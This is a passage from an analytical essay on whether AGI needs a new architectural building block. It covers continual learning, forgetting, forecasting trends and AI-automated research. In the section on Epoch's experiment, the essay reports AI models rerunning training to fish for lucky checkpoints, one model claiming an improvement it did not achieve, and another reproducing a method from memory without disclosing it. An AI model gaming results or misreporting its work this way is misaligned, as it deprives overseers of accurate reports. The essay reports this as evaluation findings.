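new S = S + β k (v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

Apart from the fading, Gated DeltaNet makes this same update at every token. The layer is training a tiny model while it processes tokens. Researchers call the tiny model's quickly changing numbers fast weights. The ordinary weights, which stay fixed, determine the keys, the values and the step sizes.

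Test-time training takes this further by replacing the table with a small neural network, which can store more complicated relations. Each gradient then depends on the network's state after earlier updates, so the updates are harder to combine than DeltaNet's, and software has to process tokens in groups to keep training fast. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) proposes several sets of weights that change at different speeds. Some change every few tokens to track the current passage, while others change only after thousands of tokens and store longer-lasting information. The published language models of this kind have only around a billion parameters.

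Fast weights alone don't give a model lasting knowledge. Software could save them at the end of a session and load them at the start of the next, but it could do the same with a KV cache, and a fast-weight table with 128 directions soon fills up. Lasting learning probably needs some way of moving experience into the model's ordinary weights, which can store much more.

### From the session into the weights

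The simplest way is to train the model on a transcript of its work. Patel points out that this teaches the wrong thing, because people don't get better at a job by memorising every conversation they had there. He prefers on-policy self-distillation, which uses the same model in two roles. The teacher has the whole session in its context and the student doesn't. The student answers a question, and for each token it writes, training compares the two models' probabilities:

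signal = log p(token, teacher) − log p(token, student)

Suppose a teacher model has a week of work at a company in its context and has learned from it that dates there always put the day first. A student model without that context starts a date with the month. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.1, the training signal is ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.79, which makes the token less likely. Where the two probabilities are equal, the signal is zero. The student therefore learns to put the day first without needing the transcript or anyone to grade its answers.

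In self-distillation, the teacher's feedback becomes less useful after the student makes a mistake, because the teacher then has to judge the rest of an answer it would never have written. A more fundamental limit is that the student learns only what the teacher could already do with the session in its context. If models are bad at spotting patterns in long contexts, as *LEAPS* suggests, self-distillation will pass that weakness on.

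A faster alternative keeps the original weights and adds a small correction to them. The usual form, LoRA, replaces a table W with W + BA, where B and A are long, thin tables. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the short side of B and A is 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4 percent as many as W. In February 2026 Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, a second network that reads a document and produces the correction at once, with no training run. A commenter cited it against Byrnes, who replied that it isn't what he means by real continual learning. Doc-to-LoRA shows that a text can be moved into the weights quickly, but not that a model can build one discovery on another.

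The products that already learn in deployment do so by pooling data from many users. The model behind Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all used to predict which edits people will accept. One person's work supplies far too little data for this. In a reply to Patel's 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that models are worse than people at learning from experience only by degree. He said they learn less from each experience and are worse at judging whether they did well, but are improving at both.

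According to Patel's essay, Llama 3 70B has 0.075 bits of weights for every token it was trained on, while each token in its context takes up 2.6 million bits of cache, about 35 million times as much. That ratio overstates how much more the model learns from a token in context than from one in training. A token chosen from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so most of the cache must be redundant. Even at 17 bits per token, though, the weights have room for less than half a percent of the training text, so the model has to learn what to leave out.

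### How much a model forgets

Changing the weights can also damage what the model has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model might have two weights, a = 6 and b = 4. It answers an old question with a + b, which gives the correct answer, 10. It answers a new question with just a, but the correct answer is 8. Training on the new question raises a to 8, which also changes the answer to the old question from 10 to 12.

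The model could have answered both questions correctly with a = 8 and b = 2. It went wrong because it trained on one question after the other. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025) makes the same point about real networks. Networks that forget one task while learning another can usually do both if they train on them together. Companies can therefore avoid much of the forgetting by mixing old data with new, but this is expensive if a model is meant to learn something every day.

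Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured the damage and a way of reducing it. They used a language model with 1.3 billion parameters in which a memory layer replaces one of the feed-forward networks. This layer is a table of about a million learned entries, and each token reads only a few dozen of them. The experiment went as follows:

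1. The model trained on a thousand trivia facts, one after another, in several wordings each.
2. For each fact, software counted how often the model read each entry, and compared this with how often it read the same entry on ordinary text.
3. Training changed only the entries that the model used unusually often for that fact. An entry that it also needed for many other texts stayed as it was.
4. Afterwards the researchers tested the model on the new facts and on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions about other things it had known before.

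They compared this with training all the weights and with LoRA. For the same amount of new knowledge, the score on the old questions fell by:

| What training changed | Fall in the score on old questions |
|---|---|
| All weights | 89 percent |
| A LoRA correction | 71 percent |
| Selected memory entries | 11 percent |

This is a big improvement, and it suggests that forgetting depends a lot on where a model stores what it learns. But it isn't yet good enough for a model that has to keep learning for years. If every further thousand facts lowered the score by another 11 percent, only 31 percent of the original score would be left after ten rounds. A skill like editing is also harder to isolate than separate facts, because it probably uses the same weights as many other skills.

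### What would settle the question

Most of this evidence covers hours of work, single documents or lists of facts, while the argument is about months on the job. These results would be more informative:

| Test | Notes, context and retraining suffice if | They don't suffice if |
|---|---|---|
| A model with fixed weights works at one company for six months | It keeps improving about as fast as a new employee | It stops improving after days or weeks |
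| Two copies get the same experience, and only one has its weights updated on the job | They stay about level | The updated copy pulls further and further ahead |
| A model trained without linear algebra gets the textbooks | It solves new kinds of problem | It can repeat the textbooks but not build on them, however much it writes |
| A company retrains its model every week on work from deployment | New skills accumulate and old ones survive | Lessons from one workplace get lost, or old skills wear away |

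The two-copy test is the most useful because it separates the value of changing the weights from the value of more experience. Both copies should have good notes and the longest context available, or the comparison would understate what the copy with fixed weights can do.

A clear win for the updated copy would show that models need to learn after deployment, but not that they need a new building block, because software can also update the weights of an ordinary transformer. To show that they need a new building block, transformers would have to keep forgetting even with the best training methods, while a design with fast weights or a separate memory learned the same things from the same data and kept its old skills. The sparse memory result is weak evidence for a new building block because it depended on a changed layer, though that layer is still part of a transformer.

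## What forecasters infer from the record

Forecasters date AGI by extending past trends, since none of the experiments described so far gives a date. They disagree about how a missing building block would affect those trends. Some think recent trends already include the discoveries that kept them going, so either nothing is missing or researchers will find the missing piece at about the usual pace. Others think the trends measure the wrong thing and that nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come.

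### Extending the trends

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, has forecast some of the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is more than most definitions of AGI require. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

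What changed their minds most was a METR study of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent eleven weeks on it and found that Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined benchmark score since October 2025, up from about 15. METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times and guessed that AI itself now accounts for about 80 percent of it:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

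On these figures, AI's help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. The update then extended several measures:

| What they extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
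| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The speed-up in research for each point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Self-reported estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The close agreement among the dates is weaker confirmation than it seems, because several of them depend on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. METR called the 80 percent a guess, and it removed from the public report its evidence that computing power can't explain the speed-up. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark questions, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be only 8 percent.

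The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup might therefore come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning late. That would be a one-time gain, whereas help from AI should keep growing.

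As the update describes them, none of these methods includes a separate probability that something is missing. The group has acknowledged a similar problem with METR's time horizons, which it used to rely on. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the method had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs before it can replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A few months earlier, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

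Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the group's *AI 2027* scenario, addresses the idea of a missing part in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. As one reader restates the argument, AI companies are content to scale up while scaling works, but if it stopped working, they could all turn to research at once and would find a new paradigm if there is one. Another reader applied this to continual learning, arguing that a company that replaces its model every couple of months has little reason to build one that learns on the job, but would have much more reason if its current approach stopped working.

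This is a good argument that the search would speed up when needed. It doesn't show how long it would take, because some problems stay unsolved for decades no matter how many people work on them.

### Why others distrust the trends

Some sceptics' arguments have held up better than others against later results. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws track how well a model predicts text, and that real comprehension might not improve along with it. He wanted to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, like those in ordinary software. The forecast in the title has done badly, because METR's time horizons have since grown from minutes to more than a day. His remedy has done better, as today's agents constantly write and run ordinary programs, although they needed no new building block to do so.

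François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, said in June 2024 that language models mostly reapply patterns from their training, and that making them larger would not lead to AGI. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 solved about three-quarters of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in an official test. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and argued that o3 was doing something a plain language model does not. He was right that scaling alone had not been enough. But as far as outsiders can tell, the addition was reinforcement learning on written reasoning, which did not require changing the model's layers. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are further evidence that models descended from the transformer can handle unfamiliar problems.

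Llion Jones and Jerry Tworek are more concerned with what researchers get to work on. Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, told a conference in October 2025 that he was sick of transformers and that competition had narrowed the field's research. Tworek, who had led work on OpenAI's reasoning models, left the company in January 2026, saying he wanted to do research that was hard to do there. He has since turned to new architectures. Neither made a dated prediction that later results could refute. Astra, released eight months after Tworek left, shows that OpenAI's approach could still produce a large improvement. If the reports of loops are right, it also shows that a leading company will change its architecture when it sees an advantage. Tworek's choice carries some weight because he had worked on the method behind the largest recent gains, though anyone working on an alternative stands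 to benefit if one is needed.

Byrnes's argument about continual learning is easier to test than any of these, because he says which ability is missing.

Extrapolators can cite the reasoning models o1 and o3 as a continuation of the trend, while sceptics can cite them as the kind of new idea that scaling could not have supplied. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss (the error in predicting unseen text) but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anyone watching only the loss would have missed it, so the sceptics are right that a single curve can measure the wrong thing, but in this case the curve led people to expect too little progress.

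### How much progress came from new architectures

Studies of past progress can show how often it depended on a new building block. They usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a model needs to reach the same performance. Because such gains multiply, the studies compare them by their logarithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a total gain of about 20,000 times over nine years, with a factor of seven from the transformer:

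log 7 / log 20,000 ≈ 20 percent

Gundlach and colleagues cite the same research for a factor of 60, which would make the share about 41 percent. Their own reconstruction gives the transformer far more credit. These are their figures for the computing budgets of 2023, compared with an LSTM:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72 percent |
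| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | 16 percent |
| Improvements whose benefit doesn't grow with scale | 2.6 times | 12 percent |
| All together | About 3,360 times | 100 percent |

The transformer's share of algorithmic progress depends on the size of the computing budget. If an architecture gives a threefold gain in small models and a 352-fold gain in large ones, while other improvements give a 2.6-fold gain at any size, the architecture's share rises from 53 to 86 percent without any new discovery. This calculation leaves out gains from balancing model size and data. At a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, which is tiny by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues think all algorithmic progress together might amount to only about a 20-fold gain.

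A steady trend in algorithmic progress can therefore come from one old discovery and steadily growing budgets. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts transformers, whose advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year as budgets grow, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about two times. A forecaster who extends the LSTM trend is assuming either that budgets will keep growing or that someone will make another discovery comparable to the transformer.

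The researchers conclude that future progress may also depend on "discovering fundamentally new architectures rather than incremental refinements". Their analysis is the best quantitative support for the sceptics, although the factor of 352, like the 77 for 2017, is extrapolated from very small models. When they changed the difference in scaling exponents by 25 percent either way, the transformer and the better balance together still accounted for most of the gain, so the broad result is more reliable than the exact factor. The analysis stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, the source of much of the progress since.

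Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, studied the years after the transformer became the dominant architecture. They trained small models on many combinations of published model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined reduction.

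The designs ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, which are both transformers. So the field made large gains for six years without replacing its main building block, and most of the measured gains didn't come from the model. But the largest compute budget was only 10¹⁹ operations. Patel and Han suspect that selecting data carefully matters less for large models, which have room for more mediocre text. They also think work on models was valuable mainly because it prevented failures and saved memory, which made larger training runs possible. An experiment at a fixed small budget doesn't measure that benefit.

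The record also leaves out company secrets. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compared the smallest models that reached a certain benchmark score. The computation needed to reach it fell about 50-fold between Google's Flan UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Progress shared across the field and methods specific to one company contributed about equally to that drop. A study like this could not easily distinguish a private change of architecture from better private data.

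OpenAI's latest figures raise the same difficulty. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and 14 percent a year after it.

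A new building block could cause a break like this, but so could catching up on a backlog of existing research. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research all at once, using computing power it already had. If so, progress will probably slow again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Under either explanation, even a four-year trend can break, so forecasters can't rely on one to predict when future advances will arrive.

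### What a missing part does to the median date

Much of the disagreement comes down to two numbers. Let q be the chance that AGI needs a building block nobody has found yet, and r the chance of finding it in any given year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that current methods would reach AGI at the end of 2028 if nothing were missing, and that a new building block would take a year to build into a full-size model. Starting from the end of 2026, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after t years, for t of two or more, is:

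q × (1 − r)^(t − 1)

The median date is when this falls to one half. With q at 75 percent and r at 10 percent, the chance is 55 percent after four years and 49 percent after five, so the median falls in late 2031. Other values give these years:

| Chance that something is missing (q) | r = 5% | r = 10% | r = 20% | r = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 60% | 2031 | 2029 | 2028 | 2028 |
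| 75% | 2035 | 2031 | 2029 | 2028 |
| 90% | 2039 | 2033 | 2030 | 2029 |

If q is at most one half, r doesn't affect the median, partly because the example fixes the date for current methods. If that date were uncertain too, r would move the median a little. But r still has a large effect on the later years. Two forecasters who both put q at 40 percent will both name 2028, which hides nearly all their disagreement if one puts r at 5 percent and the other at 40 percent. The first should expect a 25 percent chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2036, and the second a 0.4 percent chance.

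History gives only a rough idea of r. Attention in 2014 and the transformer in 2017 are two discoveries in twelve years, or about 17 percent a year. Counting from 2017 instead gives nine years without a comparable discovery. A standard rule for such cases adds one success and one failure to the record, which gives 1/11, or about 9 percent a year. With q at 75 percent, the median is 2030 at the first rate and 2032 at the second. Both rates may be too high, because they count any useful discovery, while AGI might need a particular one.

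Alexander argues, in effect, that r would rise if progress stalled. Suppose q is 90 percent and r is 5 percent until the end of 2028, when companies notice the stall and r jumps to 30 percent. The median is then 2031, eight years earlier than if r had stayed at 5 percent. To defend a late date, a sceptic therefore needs both a high q and a reason why a much larger effort would not find the missing part quickly.

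### Whether AI could find the missing part

AI could raise r by doing the searching. In the table, increasing r from 5 to 10 percent moves the median in the 75 percent row from 2035 to 2031. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that tested how well AI can invent such methods. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access to invent a technique for improving a model after pretraining. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen this method.

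On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time it achieved 15 percent, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models also reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

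Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without disclosing it, and still fell short of the original. Models therefore have trouble both thinking of new ideas and carrying out known ones. This evidence comes from only one task, which called for a new training method. A new building block would probably be harder to find, because researchers would have to pretrain models with it.

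*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a different skill, choosing experiments and interpreting their results, and AI did much better on it. In each of eight research tasks, a model made these decisions while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, with 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Human experts did the same tasks with the same coding agent. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

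The quality of the models' final results has grown much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. So the time models need to reach the experts' level is falling quickly, but they are only slowly getting further beyond it.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the final submissions against the research literature:

| Type of submission | Human experts |
|---|---|
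| Tuned: a known recipe with new settings | 20 percent |
| Composed: known parts in a new combination | 72 percent |
| Modified: a known part with a changed structure | 8 percent |
| Invented: at least one part that is new to the literature | 0 percent |

None of the 540 AI submissions counted as invented either, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. A model can therefore beat the experts on TasteVal without inventing anything, so a high multiplier is little evidence that it could find a new building block. The result doesn't show that AI can't invent, because the experts didn't invent anything here either, and forty hours on one chip may favour adapting what already exists.

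The tasks also came with a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier for Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar divide from two case studies.

The search for a new building block suits AI in one respect, because pretraining loss is a clear score and an agent could test thousands of candidate layers in small models. But results from small models can be misleading. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10 percent at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of four at 10²⁵. An agent working at the smaller scale could easily discard it. Gundlach and colleagues add that some useful designs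 might even look worse at first. Testing every candidate in larger models would take far more compute, and an AI that thinks faster would still need that compute.

Davidson expects scale dependence to only slightly slow AI that improves its own software, given how he thinks companies measure their progress. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that skill at small, well-scored experiments grows as fast as skill at frontier research. Epoch's result is a reason to doubt that assumption when it comes to inventing new methods, though AI could still speed up the search considerably by running the experiments that people think of.

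### Whether GPT-6 Astra is already AGI

Some people already call GPT-6 Astra AGI. If they are right, AGI needed no new building block, except perhaps the loops that OpenAI reportedly used.

The case for calling Astra AGI is fairly good if the term means performing well on most cognitive tasks, as in Morris and colleagues' definition. Astra needs fewer actions than the typical human tester on nearly all ARC-AGI-3 levels, and it does very well in science and mathematics. Its weaknesses don't rule this out, because people's abilities are uneven too. One reader of Astral Codex Ten doubts that humans would qualify as AGI, since they are "startlingly limited in many specific ways".

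The usual reply is that performing a task and learning a new one are different abilities. Another reader there wrote that current models already beat the average person at many office tasks but can't learn on the fly. Astra did learn within a session, since it worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them. But the reader is right that current models lack lasting learning, which Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI requires. ARC Prize didn't call Astra AGI either.

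Astra's failure to match the human paper in Epoch's experiment doesn't disqualify it from being AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because most well-educated adults couldn't invent a new training method or rebuild one from memory. The failure does count against calling Astra a superhuman AI researcher, a milestone Lifland and colleagues still put in the future.

The definition of AGI also changes q. If AGI means doing most cognitive tasks at a human level, Astra is close enough that q should be low. If it includes getting better at a job over months, nobody has shown that frozen weights and good notes are enough, so a much higher q is reasonable. Two people can therefore agree on what Astra can do and still give very different dates for AGI.
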